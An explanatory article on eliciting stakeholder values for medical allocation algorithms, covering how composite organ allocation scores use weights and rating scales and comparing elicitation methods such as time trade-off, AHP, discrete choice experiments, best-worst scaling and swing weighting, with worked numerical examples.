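# Eliciting stakeholder values for algorithms that allocate scarce medical resources

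## How allocation scores turn value judgements into priority

Medical allocation algorithms are rules, now mostly in software, that set the order in which patients receive a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Donor organs are always scarce, while ventilators and intensive care beds become scarce when a pandemic or disaster brings in more patients than hospitals can equip. Any such rule depends on a judgement about what should count in a patient's favour and by how much, which medicine alone cannot settle. This is why there is interest in elicitation, which means asking structured questions of the people with a claim to be heard (patients, donors, families, clinicians, hospitals and the public) and building their answers into the algorithm. What those answers need to specify depends on how a score produces a ranking.

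### Why there is a ranking at all

In March 2026 nearly 109,000 people were on the United States organ waiting list, about 90% of them for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund (2026), a patient charity. Its *Kidney failure* (2026) lists 97,059 people waiting for a kidney on April 3. Surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants of all organs in 2025, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that built the national matching software under a federal contract. But the number of deceased donors fell by 2.5% to 16,550, the first fall in more than a decade. Supply is hard to raise because only 3 in 1,000 people die in a way that allows donation, according to *Organ donation statistics* from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).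 Donate Life America's *National Donate Life Month 2026 Donation & Transplantation Statistics* (2026) reports that over 5,600 people a year die while waiting. Dozens of people a day leave the list because they die or become too sick for surgery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026).

More money does not solve the problem in the short run. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, observe that nobody can replace a heart or use it for another purpose, and that denying it to one person makes it available to another. Factories can make more ventilators, though seldom within the week in which patients need them. Doctors can also take a ventilator away from one patient and give it to the next, which surgeons don't do with a transplanted heart. Some people defend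 first-come, first-served in intensive care for this reason, since it spares physicians from withdrawing a ventilator when a new arrival has the stronger claim. Such shortages are familiar in medicine, and Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, a teaching text for medical students, list equipment, beds, drugs and time among the things that run short.

UNOS's *Is it really a list?* describes the transplant waiting list as a pool of patients from which software draws up a new ranking, the match run, every time an organ becomes available, so the list is not a queue. A regional non-profit, the organ procurement organisation, enters the donor's blood type, tissue type and organ size. The software searches the pool for compatible patients and ranks them according to national policy. The organisation then offers the organ to the first patient's hospital, where the transplant team has one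 hour to accept or decline before the offer passes to the next. Volunteer committees of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) write the policy; their members include transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public. They set general rules for ranking patients in advance, without knowing who will be on a given match run.

### From clinical data to a single number

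One way to order candidates is to sort them into classes, as American policy still does for adult hearts with six tiers of urgency. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, show that these tiers are coarse. Among candidates in the most urgent tier between 2010 and 2024, the interquartile range of time to death ran from 13 to 118 days, yet all of them were classed as equally urgent. A marginal change in therapy can also lift a patient into a higher tier, ahead of many others. Continuous distribution, which the United States introduced for lungs on March 9, 2023, replaces the classes with a composite allocation score.

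The score has a simple construction. An attribute is a feature that may count for or against priority, such as urgency, expected survival or waiting time. A rating scale is a function that turns a patient's clinical data on one attribute into a number between 0 and 1. A weight is the share of the total score that one attribute can contribute, so the weights add up to 1 (or to 100, where a policy counts in points). The composite allocation score multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results:

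S(x) = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(x)

Here x is the patient's data, rₖ is the rating scale for attribute k, and wₖ is that attribute's weight. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022), a conference abstract on extending the framework to livers, uses the same weighted sum.

Suppose a policy has just two attributes, urgency and expected benefit, and two patients are waiting for the same organ.

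| | Urgency rating | Benefit rating | Score at weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Score at weights 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

With equal weights on urgency and benefit, A gets the offer. If a tenth of the total weight moves from urgency to benefit, B gets it, although neither patient's condition has changed. A scores 0.4 higher on urgency and 0.3 lower on benefit, so A leads whenever 0.4 times the urgency weight exceeds 0.3 times the benefit weight. This happens when urgency carries more than three sevenths of the total, or about 43%. A weight is in effect an exchange rate between attributes. For some pairs of patients, a small error in it can change who gets the offer, but it makes no difference for others, such as when one patient rates higher on both attributes.

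Computer simulations of the lung policy suggest that the choice of weights affects outcomes across a whole population. Valapour and colleagues compared several sets of weights with the system then in force and found that deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47%, depending on the set. Deaths fell more when survival on the list had more weight and ease of transporting the organ had less. Giving equal weight to survival before and after transplant sent more organs to the people with the best expected survival afterwards. All the sets reduced waiting-list deaths, but the choice of weights changed the size of the reduction by up to 11 percentage points.

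Adding up the ratings is also a value judgement, because it lets a high rating on one attribute make up for a low rating on another. Some philosophers reject this and want a strict order of principles, in which the less important apply only once the more important are satisfied. Persad and colleagues favour balancing. An ethics paper from the OPTN (2021) presents balance as a merit of the framework, because no single attribute will decide a match. Strictly, this depends on the weights. If one weight is larger than all the others together, a patient with a full rating on that attribute will always beat a patient with a zero.

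### Facts and values inside the score

Persad and colleagues put the general point bluntly: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Biomedical facts settle a patient's prognosis, but what to do in response to a prognosis is an ethical question. The score that governed American lungs from 2005 to 2023 is a good place to see the join, because its formula was so short. In the version given by the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024), it needs two predictions for each patient, the number of days they would live in the next year without a transplant and the number they would live in the first year after one:

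raw score = days with transplant − 2 × (days without transplant)

A further step rescales the result to run from 0 to 100 without changing the order of candidates. Suppose one patient has 60 expected days without a transplant and 240 with it, and another has 140 and 340. The first scores 240 − 2 × 60 = 120 and the second 340 − 2 × 140 = 60, so the first gets the lung. If the multiplier were 1 instead of 2, the formula would measure only the days gained, and the second patient would get the lung with a score of 200 against 180. A statistician can check whether the first patient's outlook really was 60 days, but no data can show whether the multiplier should be 2, because it expresses the view that being close to death deserves weight beyond the benefit from treatment.

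The one-year horizon is the same kind of choice, though it looks more technical. Under that formula, a recipient who would live for eighteen months and one who would live for fifteen years are both credited with the full 365 days. OPTN's *Update on the continuous distribution of organs project* records that early plans for the new lung score still aimed at survival for at least one year. Transplant Living's patient guide, *How organs are matched*, now gives five years. Lengthening the horizon changes which patients look like good recipients, even if the weight on survival stays the same.

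Rating scales also carry value judgements, so a debate confined to weights would miss some of them. The glossary in OPTN's *Establish continuous distribution of lungs* raises the question of whether a candidate with twice as much medical urgency should receive twice as many points. If so, the rating scale is a straight line. Suppose the committee instead prefers a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, such as the square root. Patient A's urgency rating goes from 0.9 to about 0.95 and patient B's from 0.5 to about 0.71. At equal weights, A now scores 0.67 and B 0.70. B ranks ahead of A, although the weights and predictions haven't changed, because the curve adds fewer points for the step from serious to desperate. Surveying the public only about how important urgency is would not capture this effect.

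The factual inputs to a score also cause problems. Waiting time, for example, depends on what starts the clock. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports that in January 2023 the OPTN began to require a review of waiting times for Black kidney candidates whom an earlier equation for estimating kidney function had disadvantaged. Urgency can also shift once points depend on it. After a 2018 rule gave heart patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump relatively high priority, the share of patients on that device rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues interpret this as doctors choosing devices partly for the rank they bring. Some of those patients will have had sound medical reasons for the pump, and the percentages don't show how many. Still, an input that clinicians can influence is a weaker measure of need than its use in the formula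 implies.

### The principles that compete

The attributes reflect older ideas about fairness. Persad and colleagues sort eight of these into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They mainly distinguish insufficient principles, which leave out something relevant, from flawed ones, which include something irrelevant. An insufficient principle can still be useful in combination with others, but a flawed one makes the combination worse. The table shows their verdicts next to the closest attribute that Transplant Living lists for kidneys or lungs.

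| Principle | Verdict of Persad and colleagues | Nearest attribute in US kidney or lung policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | None |
| First-come, first-served | Exclude | Waiting time (kidney) |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Medical urgency (lung) |
| Youngest first | Include | Pediatric status (both) |
| Save the most lives | Include | None |
| Save the most life-years | Include | Survival benefit (kidney), five-year survival (lung) |
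| Instrumental value (future usefulness) | Include only in some public health emergencies | None |
| Reciprocity (past sacrifice) | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | Prior living donor (both) |

American policy relies on two of the excluded principles, first-come, first-served and sickest first. These ethicists object that first-come, first-served favours people who are well informed, can travel and need not arrange their queuing around work or children. They object to sickest first because it ignores how much good the treatment will do, and because it focuses on how ill someone is today, when a person with a slowly progressing disease may end up worse off after losing out now. A composite score meets the first objection to sickest first by adding an attribute for survival. It does not meet the second, where the ethicists disagree with the policy about values,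 and better data will not resolve that disagreement.

Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines youngest first (modified so that adolescents and young adults come before infants), prognosis, saving the most lives, lottery and, in emergencies, instrumental value. It gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chances. They answer the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone passes through every age, so priority for the young does not set one kind of person above another as priority by race or sex would. The system does not by itself produce the ranking needed for a match run. They call it a framework and state that it is not an algorithm. Because it contains no weights, agreement on the principles would still leave A and B unranked.

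OPTN's *Request for Feedback* says that the committee will use multiple methods to construct the weights. Common methods include the analytic hierarchy process, which works from ratings of how much more important one attribute is than another, and the discrete choice experiment, which infers weights from choices between described options. Persad and colleagues offer one reason for asking the public: an allocation system needs legitimacy, so it has to be understandable and open to public discussion and revision. Since a fair procedure cannot guarantee a just result, as they also note, a weight that most people endorse may still be wrong.

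### Preferences about one's own care and about other people's place in line

Clinical research on patients' preferences covers two different kinds of preference, what people want for themselves and how they think a policy should rank people, most of them strangers. In the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF Supports the Department of Health and Human Services’ New Kidney Transplant*, a kidney patient with type O-positive blood, facing an average wait of 7 to 10 years, asks whether to accept a higher-risk organ to get off the list sooner. This is a preference of the first kind. Only that patient can answer, and the answer does not weaken the principle used to rank others. Preferences of the second kind include whether years of waiting should count for more than expected survival, or whether children should come first.

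Views about how to rank patients belong in the weights and rating scales, which are set before any organ arrives. Patients' wishes about their own care can matter a great deal when they choose a hospital and when the team decides whether to accept an organ offer. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) reports that a large kidney study found a roughly 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a transplant, partly because some surgeons take kidneys that others turn down. One measure discussed in the National Kidney Foundation's *It Was About Reclaiming My Life* would have centres go over their acceptance criteria with waiting patients more often.

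The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) shows what can happen when a value judgement about health is confused with a rule for priority. A QALY score multiplies each year of life by a number for the quality of health in it. On a measure the British health service was using when Persad and colleagues wrote, moderate mobility impairment scored 0.85. Someone choosing between two treatments for themselves might find such a number helpful. But a rule that ranks people by QALYs gained would put nine more years for a patient in full health ahead of ten more years for a patient with impaired mobility (8.5 QALYs), even though a person who has adapted to using a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone else does. A person can prefer being able to walk without believing that those who cannot walk should wait longer for a heart.

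Self-interest and beliefs about fairness can also be hard to separate in a single respondent. A kidney patient who has waited a long time would benefit from a high weight for waiting time, and may also sincerely believe it is fair. Asking how much risk they would accept for an earlier transplant doesn't show whether they hold that belief or how strongly. To learn that, a researcher has to ask how other patients should be ranked, and even then the answer may partly reflect the respondent's own place in line.

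## How preferences are asked for and turned into weights

Health economists and decision analysts have several standard methods for asking people what they value. Most people who see urgency, survival and waiting time on a list will call all of them important. Most methods therefore make the respondent give something up, such as safety, years of life or another patient's treatment, and measure value by the size of the sacrifice. Each method converts answers into numbers differently, and the same person can end up with quite different weights depending on which one the researcher chose.

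### Gambles and shorter lives

Two long-established formats score a state of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In one of them, the standard gamble, the respondent imagines being in some state, such as life on dialysis, and chooses between staying in it for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. The gamble is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the state is also worth p. Someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death to get off dialysis values life on dialysis at 0.8.

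The calculation is based on expected utility theory, and *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people systematically violate its assumptions. Many have trouble with probabilities, and some dislike risk itself. A patient may refuse the gamble at 20% because they are fairly content on dialysis or because they are afraid to gamble, and the calculation produces the same number in both cases.

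The time trade-off avoids probabilities. The respondent compares t years in the state with a shorter life of x years in full health, and the value of the state is x/t at the point of indifference. If ten years on dialysis seem as good as seven healthy years, dialysis scores 0.7. This assumes that the value of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts, which is doubtful for anything that people can bear for a year but not for ten. The simple version also can't value states that people consider worse than death. A variant called lead-time time trade-off adds healthy years before the illness, so that respondents can give those up as well. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, 54% of participants using this variant rated at least one state as worse than death. One state had an average score of −0.4, while another that was worse in one respect and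 otherwise identical scored higher, at −0.147. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, looked for the causes of such inconsistencies among 1,296 respondents in China, including whether the 20 interviewers contributed to them.

Eliciting preferences is difficult partly because respondents have to imagine the health states they are valuing. According to *A new method for valuing health*, they usually have no experience of these states, may attend to only some of the features in a description, and sometimes find a combination of symptoms impossible to believe. Patients know their own condition better, but the questions may not fit their life expectancy. An offer of ten years makes little sense to a patient who expects to live five more, so Kontodimopoulos and Niakas (2006), in *Overcoming inherent problems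 of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits*, had to adapt both formats to how long their 606 Greek dialysis patients expected to live.

Both formats also concern the respondent's own life, so they have the same weakness as QALYs when used to guide allocation. *Trading people versus trading time* sets out the objection that such values leave out principles people may hold about who should come first, such as extra priority for the severely ill.

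### Trading one group of patients against another

The person trade-off, which dates from 1973, asks respondents to choose between health programmes as a planner would. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, used it in an online survey of 500 Chinese adults. In one task, programme A gives 100 people one extra year of healthy life each, and programme B gives ten extra years each to a varying number of people. Respondents first choose with 100 people in both programmes, where B is plainly better. The number in B then drops to 50, and further choices narrow the range containing the point of indifference to about five people. The respondent then picks an exact number from a drop-down menu.

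If P people gaining t years are as good as p people gaining T years, then

P × u(t) = p × u(T)

where u is the social value of a gain of that size to one person. Suppose a respondent thinks that 25 people gaining ten years match 100 people gaining one year. With the value of a ten-year gain fixed at 10, a one-year gain is worth 10 × 25/100 = 2.5. Someone who cared only about the total number of years would have stopped at 10 people, which makes a one-year gain worth 1. The respondent who says 25 is willing to lose some total benefit in order to spread it more widely.

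By this measure, 79% of the sample were not maximisers. Fang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the answers and found a turning point at 4.6 years. People tended to favour spreading smaller gains across patients and concentrating larger ones on fewer patients. The precision of that figure comes largely from the curve, because the tasks covered gains of only 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 years. Earlier studies had found thresholds in the opposite direction, with people unwilling to spread gains that were too small to be worth having. Estimates of this threshold ranged from six months in Denmark to 9.1 years among 61 Spanish undergraduates.

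The survey format influenced the answers. The order of the tasks made no difference, but Fang and colleagues report that people's answers partly followed the highest number on offer, which was 100 in the one-year task and 20 in the five-year task. Respondents also tended to pick the larger numbers in each drop-down menu. When about half of them repeated the survey two weeks later, their answers for gains of 20 and 50 years agreed only weakly with their first answers. The analysis of average answers excluded another 68 people who chose an extreme of the permitted range in at least one task. Some of them may have been refusing on principle to trade lives against years, but the menu required everyone to pick a number, so refusal looked the same as a very strong preference.

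### Ratios of importance

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), respondents compare attributes rather than patients. *A Unified Framework for the Prioritization of Organ Transplant Patients* (Lin and Harris, 2012) proposed it for American organ allocation with urgency, efficiency, benefit and equity as the main criteria, and the OPTN has since used it to consult the public. For each pair of attributes, the respondent decides which is more important and by how much. On the standard scale, given in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1987), 1 means equal importance, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme, with the even numbers for compromises. Each pair needs only one answer, because if urgency is 3 times as important as survival, survival must be 1/3 as important as urgency. With n attributes there are n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 3 for three attributes and 45 for ten.

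Suppose a respondent rates urgency against survival at 3, urgency against distance (how far the organ must travel) at 5, and survival against distance at 2. These answers fill a reciprocal matrix, in which each entry compares its row's attribute with its column's.

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
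| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of numbers w that satisfies

A w = λmax w

where A is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. The reason for using it is easiest to see with a perfectly consistent respondent. Every entry in the matrix would then be the ratio of two weights, so multiplying the matrix by the weights would return the same weights, each n times as large. They would be an eigenvector, and λmax would equal n. Real answers depart a little from this pattern, and the eigenvector is a compromise between them.

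With three attributes, taking the geometric mean of each row is an exact shortcut. For urgency, this is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. The means for survival and distance are 0.87 and 0.46. Dividing all three means by their sum, 3.80, gives the weights in the table.

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is 3 times as important as survival, and survival is twice as important as distance, urgency should be 6 times as important as distance, but the respondent said 5. As a result λmax is about 3.0037 instead of 3. The consistency index is

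CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

or about 0.0018 here. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for random matrices of this size, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.10. Had the respondent rated survival at 5 times the importance of distance, the ratio would have been about 0.12, and Saaty would have advised revising the answers. The scale causes some inconsistency of its own, since someone who puts urgency at 5 times survival and survival at 3 times distance needs a 15, and the scale stops at 9.

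A low ratio shows that the respondent's answers are consistent with each other, but not that the numbers assigned to them match what the respondent meant. If each number were replaced by its square root, so that "moderately more important" stood for about 1.7 instead of 3, the weights would be 0.49, 0.29 and 0.21. Distance would then make up 21% of the score instead of 12%, even though the respondent's answers were the same.

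With more than three attributes, the number used to represent a preference can change even the order of the weights. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, re-examine an exercise in which astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station. The astronauts stated only which feature in each pair was more important, and in NASA's manual, every such answer counted as a 2. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and found that trash removal ranked just ahead of a table, by 0.163 to 0.162. When they counted every preference as a 6 instead, the table moved ahead, by 0.147 to 0.137. The original answers had a consistency ratio of 0.08, so they would have passed the usual check. The two features were nearly tied at the original setting, so one shouldn't make too much of the example. Mazurek and Calvo also prove that weights from geometric means can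 never change order in this way, which seems a good reason to prefer them when there are more than three attributes.

### How a newcomer can reorder everyone else

Critics of the AHP have focused on a different kind of rank reversal, in which adding a third option reverses the order of the first two. This can happen when users compare the options with one another, in addition to comparing the criteria. Saaty illustrates it with investments judged equally on return and low risk.

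| | Return | Low risk | Total | Return, with savings added | Low risk, with savings added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Securities | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Savings account | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Bonds rank above securities at first, but securities rank higher once the savings account is added, even though bonds are still three times as good as securities on return and half as good on low risk. The ranking changes because the priorities under each criterion must add up to 1. The savings account gets a large share of the total for return, which reduces bonds' lead over securities on that criterion from 0.50 to 0.20. It gets very little of the total for low risk, so securities keep almost all of their lead there.

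Belton and Gear first described the problem in the 1980s. According to Mazurek and Calvo, Dyer thought many such cases violated a basic rule of rational choice, that the preference between two options should not depend on an irrelevant third. Defenders answered that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. They also proposed an "ideal mode", which compares each option with the best one on each criterion instead of with the whole set.

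The defence is hard to accept for transplant candidates, because it would let one patient overtake another when a third joined the list. It may be reasonable for someone choosing an investment, who learns something about the market from each new offer. Saaty notes that adding or removing options cannot change the order of the rest when each is rated on a fixed scale, which he calls absolute measurement. A composite allocation score has this property as long as the AHP supplies only the weights and each patient's ratings depend only on that patient's own data.

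### Important over what range?

For organ scores, the question "How much more important is urgency than distance?" has no definite answer until the respondent knows what ranges of urgency and distance are being compared. Distance hardly matters if all the hospitals are within 50 miles of the donor, but it may matter a great deal if the organ could cross a continent. A weight is the value of moving from the bottom of a rating scale to the top, so it should grow when the scale covers a wider range. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) therefore advises users to state at least the upper and lower limits of each criterion, and warns that people may otherwise have different ranges in mind.

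People don't adjust their weights to the range of outcomes on their own. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. When participants rated importance directly, the range had no effect on their weights. Weights did respond to the range, though by less than the theory requires, when participants answered trade-off questions or used swing weighting, in which people judge the value of going from the worst level of an attribute to the best. This is a problem for any AHP survey that leaves out the range, and the consistency ratio doesn't protect against it, because a respondent can give perfectly consistent answers to vague questions.

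Weights are valid only for the scales people saw when they gave their judgements. Changing a rating scale can reorder patients even if the weights stay fixed, as with the curve for urgency. According to *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, this is common to methods that use weighted averages, including AHP. When the survival horizon of the American lung score went from one year to five, any earlier public judgement about the importance of "survival" would have had to be collected again.

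### Choices between described patients

A discrete choice experiment (DCE) asks respondents to choose between two or more options, each with a stated level on every attribute. The levels vary from task to task across each attribute's range. After several tasks, researchers fit a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the choices. *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* credits Louviere and Woodworth with pioneering the method and Propper with bringing it into health economics, and describes it as now the most common way to quantify patients' preferences about health.

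The model gives each option a value V, usually a weighted sum of its attributes:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here each x is the level of an attribute and each β is a coefficient that the model has to estimate. Random utility theory adds an unobserved term for everything else that affects a choice, including inattention. Under a standard assumption about how that term varies, the probability of choosing A over B takes the logit form:

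P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

The software looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose a survey about kidneys yields 0.10 for each life-year gained and 0.20 for each year waited. Patient A would gain 10 life-years and has waited 2 years, so V is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. Patient B would gain 6 life-years and has waited 5 years, which gives 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. The formula predicts that about 55% of choices will favour B. The ratio of the two coefficients is the marginal rate of substitution:

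MRS = β(waiting) / β(life-years) = 0.20 / 0.10 = 2

One year of waiting is worth two life-years, and a composite score needs exchange rates of this kind. The ratio is also more meaningful than either coefficient alone. If respondents answered more carelessly, their choices would be more random and both coefficients would shrink, but the ratio could stay the same. The exchange rate need not be constant. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues, 2025) models household spending money as a logarithm, so the amount people would give up for a better life in other respects depends on how much they have.

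The weights calculated from these coefficients again depend on the range of each attribute. If life-years run from 0 to 20 and waiting from 0 to 5 years, the full ranges are worth 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.20 = 1.0, so the weights are two thirds and one third. If waiting runs to 10 years, its full range is also worth 2.0 and the weights are equal. Both sets of weights express the same preferences. But a committee that applied the one-third weight to a ten-year scale would halve the value of each year of waiting, from two life-years to one, probably without noticing.

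The main assumption behind a discrete choice experiment (DCE) is that people trade attributes against each other. Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, had 24 adults talk through their choices about health priorities, and found clear evidence that they made such trades in the DCE. Some respondents take shortcuts, however. Among 459 Dutch people with diabetes who chose between glucose monitors, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, found 19 who always chose the device with the best level of a single attribute. They also found a slight preference for whichever device appeared on the left, which researchers can correct for by including it in the model.

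### Decisions before the first answer

A model can estimate weights only for the attributes in the survey, so researchers settle much of the result when they choose those attributes. Respondents may still consider an attribute that the survey leaves out. If descriptions of patients mention age but not expected survival, people may favour the young because they assume the young will live longer, and the coefficient for age will then partly reflect concern for survival. Fang and colleagues made every patient in their survey 20 years old to keep age out of the answers. This controlled for age, but the survey doesn't show how the same people would have divided health gains among 70-year-olds.

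Good practice is to consult widely before settling the list of attributes. The study of glucose monitors began with a literature review and interviews with 19 patients, 5 clinicians, 2 representatives of patient organisations and 4 from industry. This produced 12 attributes, which Whichello and colleagues cut to 7 by criteria such as relevance, completeness and lack of overlap. They also required preferential independence, meaning that what someone prefers on one attribute should not depend on the level of another. This is a condition for adding up the parts. They set the levels from data on real devices, tested the draft in six think-aloud sessions, and ran a pilot with 99 people to improve the design of the choice tasks.

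Much of this matches the checklist of ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics and outcomes research. In *Exploring pain management preferences*, a discrete choice experiment about cannabis and opioids, researchers applied the checklist by taking attributes and levels from interviews with older adults in chronic pain, comparing several experimental designs for statistical efficiency, and analysing the choices with standard econometric methods. The checklist can catch a badly built survey, but researchers still have to decide whom to interview. For an allocation rule, that decision is partly political, because people who never reach a waiting list are unlikely to be interviewed about one.

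Wording can change what respondents think a question is about. Wickramasekera and colleagues tested the difference between wanting something for oneself and wanting it as a rule for others by giving nearly identical DCEs about health and living conditions to two British samples. One sample of 1,020 people chose between lives for themselves, while another of 3,009 chose which life policymakers should try to bring about for a group of others. In trial interviews with six people, some had answered the social version by referring to their own retirement or illness, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to remind respondents that the question was not about their personal preference.

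The values for physical health, mental health, loneliness and neighbourhood safety did not differ significantly between the personal and social versions, but those for employment and housing did. People preferred being retired to caring for a sick relative when choosing for themselves, and reversed the order when choosing for others. Personal answers may therefore be an acceptable substitute for social ones on the health attributes. But the social version described alternative outcomes for a single group, and the researchers designed it to avoid comparisons between people. Organ policy consists almost entirely of such comparisons, so the result may not carry over.

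Studies also vary a good deal in how much they explain to respondents. Whichello and colleagues gave a paragraph on each attribute and expressed risks as a number of people out of 100. Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, gave Australians some background on organ donation but did not explain what each principle meant or would lead to. Short descriptions keep the researchers' own views out of the survey but leave respondents to guess at consequences. For example, a person who votes to prioritise the sickest patients may not realise that this could lower average survival after transplant.

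### Best and worst from a long list

The Australian survey covered 29 principles of kidney allocation, far too many for a DCE, so Sypek and colleagues used best-worst scaling. In each task, respondents saw a subset of the principles and picked the most and least important. Members of the public did 10 tasks and professionals did 15. The subsets presented the principles in balanced combinations. The principles came from earlier Australian studies, a literature review and an expert panel.

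The analysis extends the logit formula. Each principle i has a coefficient bᵢ, and the probability that a respondent picks it as most important from a set is

P(most important = i) = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

where the sum covers all the principles in that set. The pick for least important follows the same formula with the signs of the coefficients reversed, applied to the principles that are left. Sypek and colleagues then stretched the results onto a scale from 0 for the least important principle to 100 for the most important.

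Unlike ordinary ratings, this format prevents respondents from calling everything critically important. *Stated Preference Research in Otolaryngology* adds that it avoids the bias that arises when people favour different parts of a rating scale. The task also takes fairly little effort, and 87% of the 1,237 people recruited from the public completed the survey.

The scores are easy to misread, though, because a zero means only that a principle came last among the 29. It might still deserve some weight. A more serious problem for an allocation score is that the principles have no levels. "Priority for those who have waited longest" doesn't specify whether the difference is a month or six years, so the scores can't be used to calculate how much a year of waiting should count relative to a year of life. Best-worst scaling is better suited to choosing the attributes for a DCE than to replacing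 one.

A comment box can reveal considerations that a fixed list of principles misses. In the comments at the end of the survey, members of the public raised patients' lifestyles and criminal behaviour, which the 29 principles did not cover. Whether a policy should take these into account is a separate question.

### When the same people answer two ways

Comparisons between methods usually involve different samples, so it is unclear whether the people or the questions account for the differences. In the glucose monitor study, all 459 people did both a discrete choice experiment (DCE) and a swing-weighting exercise, half in each order. For swing weighting, they ranked seven improvements, each taking one attribute from its worst level to its best, then gave 100 points to the top one and up to 100 to each of the others. An attribute's weight was its share of a person's total points, averaged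 over everyone. The DCE weights in the table are calculated from the coefficients that Whichello and colleagues published, with a weight again defined as the value of an attribute's full range.

| Attribute of the monitor | Weight from DCE | Weight from swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | 53% | 17% |
| Precision | 15% | 16% |
| Skin irritation | 11% | 12% |
| Number of fingerpricks | 9% | 15% |
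| Effort | 5% | 13% |
| Alarms | 4% | 12% |
| Type of glucose information | 4% | 14% |

Both methods ranked cost first and precision second, but their results otherwise had little in common. The largest weight was 14.9 times the smallest in the DCE and 1.4 times the smallest in swing weighting. The order of the exercises made no notable difference. If these had been weights for an organ score, the DCE would have produced a policy dominated by one attribute, while swing weighting would have produced one in which all seven counted about equally.

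Part of the explanation is that giving points to one attribute did not leave fewer for the others. Respondents could give every attribute 90 points, and over 55% gave the same number to at least two attributes. Whichello and colleagues considered making the points add up to 100, but judged that this would take too much mental arithmetic with seven attributes. When they ignored the points and calculated weights from the rankings alone, the spread was hardly any wider, at 1.5 to 1.

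Respondents also found the DCE easier to understand, rating it 4.71 on average against 3.85 for swing weighting, on a scale from 1 (hardest) to 6. People with low numeracy agreed. Fewer people dropped out during the DCE, 101 against 165. Whichello and colleagues conclude that the DCE was the more informative method here. That seems fair on ease, but a wide spread of weights doesn't show that they are correct. The DCE always listed cost last, while the swing exercise shuffled its list. Some people may have skimmed the attributes in the middle of the DCE's list, which would exaggerate the weight on cost. The study doesn't show which set of weights these patients would endorse if they saw both.

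The choice between swing weighting and a discrete choice experiment (DCE) is sometimes practical. Swing weighting can handle more attributes, and samples too small for a choice model, as in rare diseases. The case for a DCE is stronger for an organ score with a few measurable attributes and a large public to survey, mainly because a DCE keeps the attributes' ranges in view and makes people give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

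### Talking it through

Surveys leave little time for reflection. The Dutch respondents took an average of 19 minutes to complete both exercises. In the Australian survey, many of those who commented felt poorly equipped to decide about kidneys, and some wrote of the burden of "playing God" and wanted to leave the matter to doctors. To address this, deliberative forums bring people together to hear evidence and question experts before they state their preferences.

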